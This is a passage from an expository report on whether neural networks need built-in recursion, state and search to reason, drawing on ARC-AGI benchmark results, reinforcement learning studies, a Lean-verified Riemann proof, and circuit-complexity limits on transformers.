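In one test of this, called Pathfinder, a network must decide whether a path connects two markers in an image. Feedforward networks needed more layers as the paths got longer. A network with a single recurrent layer, whose units repeatedly exchange signals, did better than every feedforward network in the comparison, though those had orders of magnitude more parameters. This is stronger evidence than the same-different experiments, because the task takes more computation as the path gets longer and the best-performing network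 was recurrent.

It is still evidence about efficiency, since a deep enough feedforward network could reproduce the loop's steps. Kreiman and Serre see the loop's flexibility as a critical advantage because the number of steps a task will take isn't known in advance.

### Fast and slow thinking

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised a distinction between two kinds of thinking in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). System 1 is quick and automatic, as when someone sees that a face is angry. System 2 is slow and takes effort, as when someone multiplies 17 by 24. In a 2019 lecture, *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, Bengio argued that neural networks had mostly mastered the first kind. He thinks people can recombine what they know in unfamiliar situations because conscious thought handles a few concepts at a time, in sequence. He wants to give neural networks this ability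 through attention and specialised modules, without attaching a classical symbolic program.

The distinction between System 1 and System 2 describes how thinking feels and how long it takes, and neither is a reliable guide to the underlying computation. Following the cups in a shell game feels effortless, for example, but requires a state that tracks the ball's location. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues go further and argue that even automatic, intuitive thought has logical structure. If so, the two systems don't correspond to pattern recognition and symbol manipulation. Kahneman himself called the systems fictitious characters. Bengio's claim about sequential steps is the useful part of his argument, because researchers can test it without deciding how many systems a mind has.

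### A new program for each problem

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill from intelligence, which it defines as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Enough training data can produce skill at any one task, so a high score may be weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet argues that a large language model stores many reusable procedures, but that a new problem calls for a combination of procedures that nobody has stored. The system has to assemble and test that combination on the spot, through what this report calls search over programs.

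Chollet designed ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1, so that memorised solutions would be of little use, because each puzzle has its own rule. For five years, low scores suggested that he had succeeded. According to The Decoder, he noted that even GPT-4.5, a far larger model than its predecessors, reached only about 10%, while people consistently scored above 95%. In the abstract for *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (Chollet, 2025), he wrote that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization".

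The jump came in December 2024 from OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Willison (2024) quotes Chollet's announcement that o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, where GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o 5% in 2024. The timing suits Chollet, since scores rose when models began to do more work on each problem and had barely moved as they grew. (OpenAI had also trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

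ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, was harder, and o3 scored under 3% on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best entry in the 2025 competition reached 24%. It called the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly improves its solution to one puzzle, the defining theme of the year. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmarks, listed 37.6% for the best commercial model and 54% for a refinement system built on another commercial model. But Chollet and colleagues wrote that the reasoning of the best models was still tied to "knowledge coverage", which is closer to what a supporter of scaling would expect.

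*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a year later the best competition entry scored 91.25%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard. In this system, several copies of a language model write and test candidate programs for a puzzle, and another agent inspects and revises their answers. This is very nearly what Chollet had asked for, with a pretrained language model proposing the programs. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices, not to program-writing alone.

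### What GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% measures

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for the best AI. The human figure is a reference level rather than an average. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

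By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, and in September its successor GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists the two scores side by side, with a footnote that Astra ran under different harness settings. The harness is the program that shows a model the game and passes on its moves. The harness for GPT-5.6 Sol discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew long. The model could see some past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each turn.

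ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* confirms the 99.9% score, which was achieved with the Provider Adapter, which preserves private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. It also reports a score of 62.7% under the foundation's Standard harness, where a model keeps only the notes it writes.

| Model | What carries over between moves | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Recent moves and brief notes | Semi-private | 7.8% |
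| GPT-5.6 Sol | Recent moves and brief notes | Public | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private reasoning and a condensed history | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Notes the model chooses to keep | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private reasoning and a condensed history | Semi-private | 99.9% |

The fairer comparison is therefore between 7.8% and 62.7%, still a very large gain for one generation of models. Models other than Astra also scored high. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in November, without naming the harness.

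These scores don't settle which view is right, because several of the disputed mechanisms are present at once. Astra writes out reasoning steps and can read them back. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) also discusses rumours that Astra runs some of its layers in a loop. Astra may be better because of its size, its training, such loops, or better use of the steps it writes out, and a total score can't separate these explanations.

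ARC Prize also varied how much private reasoning Astra did before each move. With the Provider Adapter this hardly mattered, as every setting from "none" to "max" scored between 96.7% and 99.9%. With the Standard harness the scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% (oddly, "none" did better than "low"). Even at "none", Astra makes many moves in a game and can consult the record of earlier ones, so its performance involves far more than a single forward pass. That weakens any argument for scaling that treats the 96.7% as reasoning without written steps. Keeping earlier work seems to have mattered more than deliberating at length over each move.

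A different experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol gives Chollet better support. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues built a harness that makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games without this harness and 95.35% with it, with no change to the model's parameters. Part of the rise came from giving the model a second attempt at games where it had scored below 80 and keeping the better result. Even so, the model evidently already had most of the knowledge it needed but lacked a way to organise it.

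### Must the mechanisms exist, or must engineers build them?

Training can produce mechanisms that nobody designed, so a mechanism could be necessary for good reasoning without engineers having to build it in. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument requires only that the mechanism exist in any system that reasons well. Marcus, with his hand-written module for symbols, is committed to the claim that engineers must build it in.

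The claim that symbols must be built in now looks weak. Astra invented its own shorthand for its notes on the games. ARC Prize's published examples include "extend8 to3", for lengthening a mechanism of colour 8, and "retract10 to2", for shortening another. Each has an operation, a thing it applies to and a value, much like the structure Fodor thought the mind must have. Astra also wrote its own search algorithms and planners when ARC Prize tested it in a harness that let it run code.

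The claim about building is better supported for loops and memory. Engineers wrote the procedure that feeds a model's text back to it, and they decide what the harness keeps. When the July harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, nothing the model had learned in training made up for the loss.

The claim that reasoning has mechanisms of its own would be weakened if a model with no loops, no written steps and no record between moves could keep solving unfamiliar problems as the number of dependent steps grew well beyond its training, without being made larger. High scores on short puzzles wouldn't be enough. Defenders of the claim would also have to say beforehand what counts as state or search inside a network. Otherwise, they could attribute any success to a mechanism the network had learned.

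The claim that designers need to build in state and search would fail if a plain network, trained on ordinary data, learned to maintain state and search among alternatives as well as systems with those parts built in, using the same amount of computation. It would gain support if larger models kept failing at some kind of problem until an engineer added the missing component, and then succeeded with their parameters unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol largely succeeded in this way once Zeng and colleagues made it write programs.

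## The case that a trained network gets those mechanisms by writing out its steps

A third view is that reasoning needs recursion, persistent state and search, but that engineers don't have to build them into the network. A language model already takes its own output as input. If it learns to write useful intermediate steps, it can loop by working from its earlier steps, and the text can store its state and record what it has tried. An ordinary network would then suffice if it were large enough, well trained and given room to write out its steps.

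Sceptics reply that such text may only look like reasoning. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees in *The rise of reasoning machines* (Interconnects, 2025) that its appearance proves nothing, since a tiny program could print something similar. His evidence is that models use these steps to solve real tasks, breaking a problem down and trying again until they reach an answer.

### One problem, step by step

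Three cups stand in the order red, green, blue. The task is to reach the order blue, red, green with two swaps of neighbouring cups. A model might write:

1. Start: red, green, blue.
2. Swap left and middle: green, red, blue.
3. Swap middle and right: green, blue, red.
4. That is not the target. Go back to red, green, blue.
5. Swap middle and right: red, blue, green.
6. Swap left and middle: blue, red, green. Done.

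The computation is recursive because each swap starts from the result of the previous one. The network writes about twenty lines for a problem with twenty swaps, so each forward pass handles only a small part of the computation.

The state is the order at the end of each line. To write line 3, the model needs only line 2 and the next swap.

Line 4 is a backtracking step in a search. The model compares its result with the target, abandons that attempt and returns to an earlier order. The failed attempt stays in the text, which makes it easier to avoid repeating. If the model learned to do this in training, the backtracking is learned search.

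Writing out steps also gets around a limit in the transformer's design. Attention lets a later position use what earlier positions computed, but that information only moves up through the layers, so a result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Complexity theorists have proved, under standard assumptions, that written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve problems it could not solve without them.

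### How rewarding right answers strengthens this

A model trained only to predict text has seen people work through problems and correct themselves, so it sometimes does the same. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers makes this more dependable. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the common method, which works with groups of attempts:

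1. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, often eight or sixteen.
2. A program checks each final answer and gives it a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program scores each solution against its group, using $\hat{A}_i = (r_i - \bar{r})/\sigma_r$, where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in solutions with positive scores become more likely, and those in solutions with negative scores less likely.
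5. The adjusted model writes new solutions, and the cycle repeats.

If two of eight solutions are right, for example, each right one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58.

Training that grades only the final answer can still improve the steps leading to it. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, suppose that sound reasoning reaches the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and flawed reasoning with a lower probability $\beta$. If a share $p$ of the solutions are sound, the average score of a sound solution is proportional to $(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)$, which is positive, and that of a flawed one to $-p(\alpha-\beta)$, which is negative. Training therefore tends to raise $p$. By the same logic, if rechecking a result makes a right answer more likely, the model should learn to recheck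 more often.

With this method, if every attempt in a group fails, the average is 0, every score is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. Rewards for right answers can only strengthen something the model already does occasionally.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reinforcement learning changes what a model writes. The study gave 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to a small base model (one trained only to predict text) and to a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. The training raised the success rate from 10.0% to 19.3%. It also doubled the length of the solutions and increased the use of the word "Wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 times per solution.

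The researchers then let the base model write the solutions, but replaced its token with the other model's wherever the two preferred different ones. Replacing only about 4% of the tokens recovered 90.5% of the gain. In one case the replacement was "Wait", right after a total of 809, and the base model then checked for double counting. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain. But "Wait" helps only in the right places, since a fixed rule that inserted it after formulas cut success to 4.5%.

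This is good evidence that the text contributes to the reasoning, because a few borrowed words redirected everything the base model wrote afterwards without any change to its parameters. The network also contributes, since choosing those words required a trained model.

### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by measuring pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. As k grows, the trained model's lead over its base model should persist if training adds new abilities, but shrink if training only makes the model more reliable.

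On mathematics, programming and visual problems, the trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues concluded that a trained model's reasoning stays within the bounds of its base model. Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions, however, raised its results at every number of attempts.

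Wen and colleagues objected that a model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer by luck. They had another language model judge the reasoning, and counted a solution only if both its reasoning and its answer were right. By that measure, the trained model beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. But luck can't explain all of the base model's correct answers, because Yue and colleagues had checked by hand some hard AIME problems that it rarely solved, and in five of six clear cases at least one solution was valid.

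*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct challenge. The researchers asked a small model to write programs in an invented language based on a game about sorting robots. The base model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts, and training with pass-or-fail rewards didn't help, as expected from the blind spot. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed before switching back to pass-or-fail. The model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. "Bringing out" is a strained description of this result, although 128 failures don't prove that the base model could never succeed.

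Other experiments found firmer limits. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols. In some problems it had to find the result of a series of operations, and in others it was given the result and had to find the starting number. One version of the model learned to work forwards, one backwards and one both ways, and all three got about 80% right on problems of two to five steps. After reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, the forward model levelled off at about 60% and the backward model at about 50%. The model with both strategies passed 95% and had learned which strategy suited which problem. None of the models developed a strategy it had not already seen.

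The results on combining skills conflict:

- *OMEGA* (2025) reports that models trained on separate mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed two of them together, and almost always failed when it needed a new kind of solution.
- Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models went on to solve larger puzzles, and puzzles whose solutions had a structure they had not met in training.
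- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Practice on combined tasks carried over to the separate skills much better than practice on separate skills carried over to combined tasks.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training creates new chains of reasoning by making the individual steps more reliable. If a model gets each step of a ten-step problem right half the time, it will solve the whole problem about once in a thousand attempts. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, it will succeed about 60% of the time. Researchers could describe this same change as a sharper version of old skills or as a new ability.

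*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) concludes that the result of training depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces a complete solution, training makes it do so more often. If it knows every step but never combines them, training may fail because there is nothing to reward. In Qu's experiments on small models, a modest number of examples of combined steps was enough for training to start working. Cai and colleagues similarly used about twenty worked solutions per round from a stronger model. Success over 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by 0.5.

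The view that text supplies the mechanisms could hold whether or not Yue and colleagues are right. If they are, a network already learns to write usable loops and retractions from predicting text, which is what the view requires. But their finding would also imply a limit on how far a model can improve through practice alone, since it would search only among familiar kinds of solutions.

### The puzzles in "The Illusion of Thinking"

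If written steps supply recursion and state, a model should be able to follow a simple procedure for many steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested this with four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping two colours of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

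"The Illusion of Thinking" compared models that reason at length, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer more directly. The direct versions did as well or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but beyond some level of difficulty the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse they also wrote less, although they were well below their token limits.

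Even giving the models the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help. This result is the hardest to reconcile with the view that written steps supply the mechanisms, because a model that has the procedure doesn't need search, only recursion and persistent state.

Critics objected to the tests. Lambert argues in Interconnects that models could not write enough tokens to list the moves for the larger towers, and that failures on particular puzzles can't show that models never reason. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) describes a preliminary test in which several models were asked for a program that solves the 15-disk tower and were very often right. The full solution has 32,767 moves, but the program takes under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs had no solution, because a boat that holds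 three people is too small for them.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper in response. They dropped the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks, and showed that the failures began well within the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The models also failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

The objection about output limits therefore doesn't hold for the smaller towers, and the one about impossible puzzles doesn't affect the three-pair result. The successful programs show that the models could express the recursive rule, but the computer running the programs kept track of the disks.

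Small errors could explain part of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would finish seven disks about 28% of the time and eight disks about 8% of the time, without any sudden barrier. But it would finish an 11-move crossing about 90% of the time. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such crossings in training. If so, the models could write out their steps on both puzzles but used this ability well mainly on familiar ones.

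The answer format may also have made the task harder, because it required only a list of moves, with no record of where the disks were. The models were free to write down the positions while thinking.

All these models date from early 2025, and newer ones follow a procedure for much longer. When it could consult its earlier reasoning, GPT-6 Astra got a near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which required long series of dependent moves. This suggests the collapse points were limits of that generation of models rather than of written reasoning in general. It does not show how far a model can now get through the Tower of Hanoi without notes or code.

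### A proof of 17 million lines

Mathematics provides the most impressive example of written reasoning so far. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, holds that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), there was no conventional paper, only a four-page note and the proof itself in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

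The proof has about 17 million lines. The day after its release, the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independently written checkers had accepted it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

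A Lean proof gives written reasoning stricter forms of recursion, persistent state and search. A theorem can build on earlier theorems, which build on others. The files store what the author has already proved, so later work can use a result without repeating its proof. When a step doesn't follow, the checker rejects it, and the author has to try something else. A few slips ruin a Tower of Hanoi solution, but an author with a checker can find and repair them.

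The proof is strong evidence that a trained network, given text and tools, can take part in extremely long reasoning on an unsolved problem. It provides very little evidence about what a single forward pass can do. At ten tokens a line, writing out the final version alone would take 170 million passes, each of which could draw on earlier results. Alpöge also contributed, and Lean checked the proof. One pass might have produced a routine symbol and another the choice of a key idea, but the finished proof doesn't show which passes did the difficult work. To measure what one pass can do, researchers have to stop a model from writing any steps.

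Feeding a network's output back in as input was not enough by itself either. GPT-3 already worked this way in 2020, and it was nowhere near proving such things. Since then, the network and its training have changed, as well as the amount it writes.

### Where the three views disagree

The Riemann proof is consistent with all three views, since each allows for a large network with text and tools to reason well. The views lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers remove the text, add loops or change the size of the network.

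| Point | Perception-like computation at scale | Mechanisms of its own | Mechanisms through written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of fixed depth | Real for very long problems, but large networks rarely reach them in practice | They cause failures in ordinary reasoning | They limit each forward pass, and writing gets around them |
| Growth of no-CoT reasoning | Continues steadily as networks grow | Stalls on problems with many dependent steps | Continues slowly, far behind reasoning with written steps |
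| Gains from loops | Mostly fewer parameters, with little new ability | Large, especially on problems longer than those in training | Modest for a model that can already write |
| Need for state | A large network can usually work the situation out again from the input | A network needs a record that it updates as it goes | Necessary, but text and notes can hold it |
| Learned search | Mostly unnecessary, because the network recognises good answers | Necessary, whether training or engineers supply it | Appears in the text as attempts and retractions, and grows with reinforcement learning |
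| Size | A fixed multiple of a perception network, or steady gains from more parameters | A smaller network can be enough if it has the right mechanisms | A moderately large network, with much of the cost in the length of the text |

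## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

Supporters of all three views accept that a fixed number of layers limits what a forward pass can do, but they disagree about whether ordinary reasoning ever reaches that limit. Complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time, memory or hardware they take, makes the limit precise. It also shows that a long chain of dependent steps doesn't always require a deep network, so the limit is easy to overstate.

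### Eight shuffles in three rounds

Five cups in a row, in places numbered 1 to 5, can be shuffled in 120 ways. A five-digit code can describe each shuffle. The first digit gives the new place of the cup that was in place 1, the second digit gives the new place of the cup that was in place 2, and so on. For example, 21345 swaps the first two cups, while 23451 moves the last cup to the front and every other cup one place to the right.

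Suppose the ball starts in place 1 and someone performs these eight shuffles in order: 21345, 23451, 13245, 54321, 12354, 23451, 32145, 12435. The obvious method is to follow the ball. The first shuffle takes it to place 2, the second to place 3, and the other six to places 2, 4, 5, 1, 3 and 4. This method takes eight steps, and each step after the first needs the result of the one before it.

The alternative is to combine neighbouring shuffles first and find the ball afterwards. Doing 21345 and then 23451 has the same effect as the single shuffle 32451. The cup in place 1 goes to place 2 and then to place 3, so the first digit is 3. Nobody needs to know where the ball is to work this out, so four people could combine the four pairs at the same time. Two people could then combine those four results into two, and one person could combine the last two.

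| Round | Shuffles left |
|---|---|
| Start | 21345, 23451, 13245, 54321, 12354, 23451, 32145, 12435 |
| 1 | 32451, 53421, 23415, 42135 |
| 2 | 43215, 21345 |
| 3 | 43125 |

The last code begins with 4, so the ball ends up in place 4, as before.

Each round halves the number of shuffles, so 8 shuffles take 3 rounds, 300 take 9, and 1,024 take 10. The total work is larger than before, because every combination involves all five cups and not just the one with the ball, but most of it happens in parallel. In a network, the pairwise method uses more width and much less depth.

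The method works because composing shuffles is associative, meaning they can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. Doing A and B together and then C gives the same result as doing A and then B and C together. Some of the transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas trained learned a version of this method.

### Three classes of problem

Theorists use circuits to say which problems have such shortcuts. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines a circuit as a set of gates wired together without loops, each of which turns ones and zeros into a single one or zero. A NOT gate reverses its input. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through on its way to the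 output. Kolaitis and Sengupta think circuits suit transformers better than the older classification by grammars and automata, because transformers compute in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

A circuit accepts inputs of one length only. Theorists therefore imagine a separate circuit for each input length $n$ and study how the circuits grow as $n$ does. Three classes matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve with threshold gates, which output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. (Majority gates are one kind.) The circuits may get larger as $n$ grows, but only in line with some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Theorists call this polynomial growth.
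- NC¹ contains the problems that circuits can solve when each gate has at most two inputs and the depth grows with the logarithm of $n$. Each doubling of the input adds only a constant amount of depth.
- P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, however many of the steps have to wait for one another.

Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is also in P. Nobody has proved that NC¹ contains any problem outside TC⁰, or that P contains any outside NC¹.

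A cup game with two cups is in TC⁰ because threshold gates can compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even. One level of gates tests whether there was at least one swap, at least two, and so on, and a second level computes the answer from the results.

Five cups seem to be harder. Pairwise composition puts the five-cup game in NC¹, and in 1989 the computer scientist David Barrington proved that any problem in NC¹ can be turned into a string of five-cup shuffles. This makes the game "complete" for NC¹, as *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) reports, meaning that it is as hard as any problem in the class. If constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size could solve the five-cup game, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Most theorists doubt that they are. The game needs at least five cups to be complete, because shuffles of four or fewer break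 down into stages that a circuit can handle by counting.

### The ceiling on a standard transformer

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a standard transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it answers without writing any steps. Each layer multiplies numbers, adds them up across positions and divides. Threshold circuits can do all of this in constant depth, even for thousands of numbers at once, so a fixed number of layers can be converted into a circuit of fixed depth.

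*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) sets out the assumptions behind the result. The number of layers must stay the same as the text gets longer. The number of binary digits used for each number inside the network may grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the text's length, which is about enough to count the positions in the text or point to one of them. The codes for each token's position must also be easy to compute.

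If the number of digits stays constant and the network rounds after every operation, it can compute only functions in a smaller class called AC⁰. This class consists of what polynomial-size, constant-depth circuits can compute with AND, OR and NOT gates but no majority gates. Theorists proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot determine whether a long input contains an odd or even number of 1s. Such a network would therefore fail even with two cups on long enough inputs, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture.

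The TC⁰ ceiling applies for any parameter values, so better training data can't raise it. Transformers may not reach it, since theorists conjecture that they can't solve some problems in TC⁰.

### Why arbitrary programs have no known shortcut

The steps of a program are associative. Running steps 1 and 2 as a block and then step 3 gives the same result as running step 1 and then steps 2 and 3 as a block. The pairwise method would therefore always give the right answer, but the size of the blocks keeps it from being a shortcut.

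The effect of a block of shuffles fits into five digits, however many shuffles it combines. But a program with just 100 bits of memory can be in about $10^{30}$ states, and describing what a block of its steps does may require an entry for each state. Working on the second half of the program before the first half has finished means preparing for every state the first half could end in. Following the program one step at a time is slow, but it involves only the states that occur.

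Some updates do stay compact when combined. If the program only adds numbers to a total, a block of a thousand additions is just one larger addition. Mozer and colleagues describe the favourable case more generally as one where a single layer can compute the combined effect of many updates. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that if a few layers can perform some associative operation on two items, then about $\log n$ times as many layers can perform it on $n$ items. This covers multiplying matrices that come from a fixed set. It is unclear whether the network could multiply even two matrices of arbitrary whole numbers.

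The hardest problems in P are the P-complete ones, and any problem in P can be turned into any of them. One is to work out a circuit's output from its wiring and inputs. Another, closer to everyday reasoning, is to decide whether a conclusion follows from some facts and a list of rules such as "if A and B, then C", which are called Horn clauses. A solver can apply every rule that fits, add the new facts and repeat, but each round may produce only one fact that the next round needs. If polynomial-size circuits whose depth grew with $\log n$, or even with a fixed power of $\log n$, could always solve this problem, then every problem in P would have a fast parallel solution, which most theorists don't expect.

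An unknown shortcut may still exist, though. Bipartite matching is the task of pairing off the members of two groups so that everyone gets a partner they accept. Ordinary computers have long been able to do this in polynomial time, but since the 1980s nobody had known whether many processors working in parallel could do it very fast without randomness. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof that they can, which five researchers posted in June 2026.

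### More layers, more text or more width

Some ways of giving a transformer more computation for longer inputs are more useful than others. The table combines results from Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper and their 2023 paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. In the table, $n$ is the input length.

| What grows with the input | How fast | What the model can then solve |
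|---|---|---|
| Layers | $\log n$ | All regular languages, and graph connectivity |
| Written steps | $\log n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| Written steps | $n$ | All regular languages |
| Written steps | Any fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems in P |
| Width | Any fixed power of $n$ | Still only problems in TC⁰ |

A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can check by reading one symbol at a time. The five-cup game is of this kind, since the cups have only 120 possible orders. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is a looped model that combines neighbouring pieces of the input, much as in the example above. It runs a block of 8 layers once per round and finishes with 9 more, so 1,024 shuffles take 89 layers. If the layers don't have to share parameters, $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough, or 45 for the same input. By that formula,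 a model with 32 layers can handle about 64 shuffles, and one with 80 layers about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, but those figures leave out the rounding up.)

In graph connectivity, the model gets a map of points and links and has to decide whether a path leads from one point to another. Following rules that each have a single condition, such as "if A, then B", is the same problem. Doubling works here too. The network starts with the direct links, then marks every pair of points that it can join through some third point, which covers all paths of up to two links. The next round covers paths of up to four links, and the one after that eight. No such shortcut is known for rules with two conditions, which make the problem P-complete.

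A model that writes out its steps needs about one line per shuffle, but each pass is easy. To prove the result about P, Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate a general-purpose computer by writing one token for each step and using attention to look up what it stored earlier. Their proof assumes small changes to the standard design and an idealised form of attention that divides its weight equally among the best matches. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of passes may well be impractical.

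A very short chain of thought adds nothing to what the model can do in principle. If a model may write ten tokens and has two choices for each, it can produce only 1,024 texts. A constant-depth circuit can check all of them at once and pick out the one the model would have written. If the chain grows only with $\log n$, where $n$ is the input length, the number of possible texts stays polynomial in $n$, so the same method works for every input length.

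Using depth instead of text mostly reduces waiting time, since ten rounds do the work of about a thousand written orders. The total arithmetic may be similar, because the extra layers have to process every position in the input, while each written token sends only one new position through the network.

Width is the weakest substitute for depth. A shallow network could in principle store the answer to every possible game, but there are about 43 quadrillion different sequences of just eight shuffles. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a network with a fixed number of layers stays in TC⁰ even with longer lists of numbers at each position or blank tokens for extra computation, as long as the growth is polynomial and the parameters for each input length are easy enough to compute. They note that width may matter more for problems that depend on knowledge or split easily into parallel parts.

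They also tested this by training small transformers on a restricted five-cup game that allowed only the 60 shuffles that amount to an even number of swaps. Each model saw 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles. They measured the furthest point in a sequence at which a model was still at least 95% accurate, and took the best of several runs for each size. One series of models had 6 to 24 layers and a fixed width, and another had 6 layers and widths from 128 to 1,024.

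Adding about five layers doubled the number of shuffles a model could handle, while doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. A model with 6 layers and a width of 512 can handle about 23 shuffles, and one with 24 layers about 310, according to the lines that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their results. The 6-layer model would need hundreds of trillions of numbers at each position to reach 310 through width alone. This width is extrapolated from only four widths, but the difference between the two trends is clear.

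### Do the limits apply to real problems?

One objection is that the theorems are about inputs of any length, while real inputs have limited length. This is a good objection for the five-cup game, because an 80-layer network could handle more shuffles than anyone is likely to describe to it.

Sometimes the number of tokens becomes impractical before the number of layers does. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that 32 layers are enough to solve connectivity for 128 points and 80 layers for 2.1 billion, but their method also uses $n^3$ blank tokens for $n$ points. That is about two million tokens for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion, so the 80-layer figure has no practical meaning.

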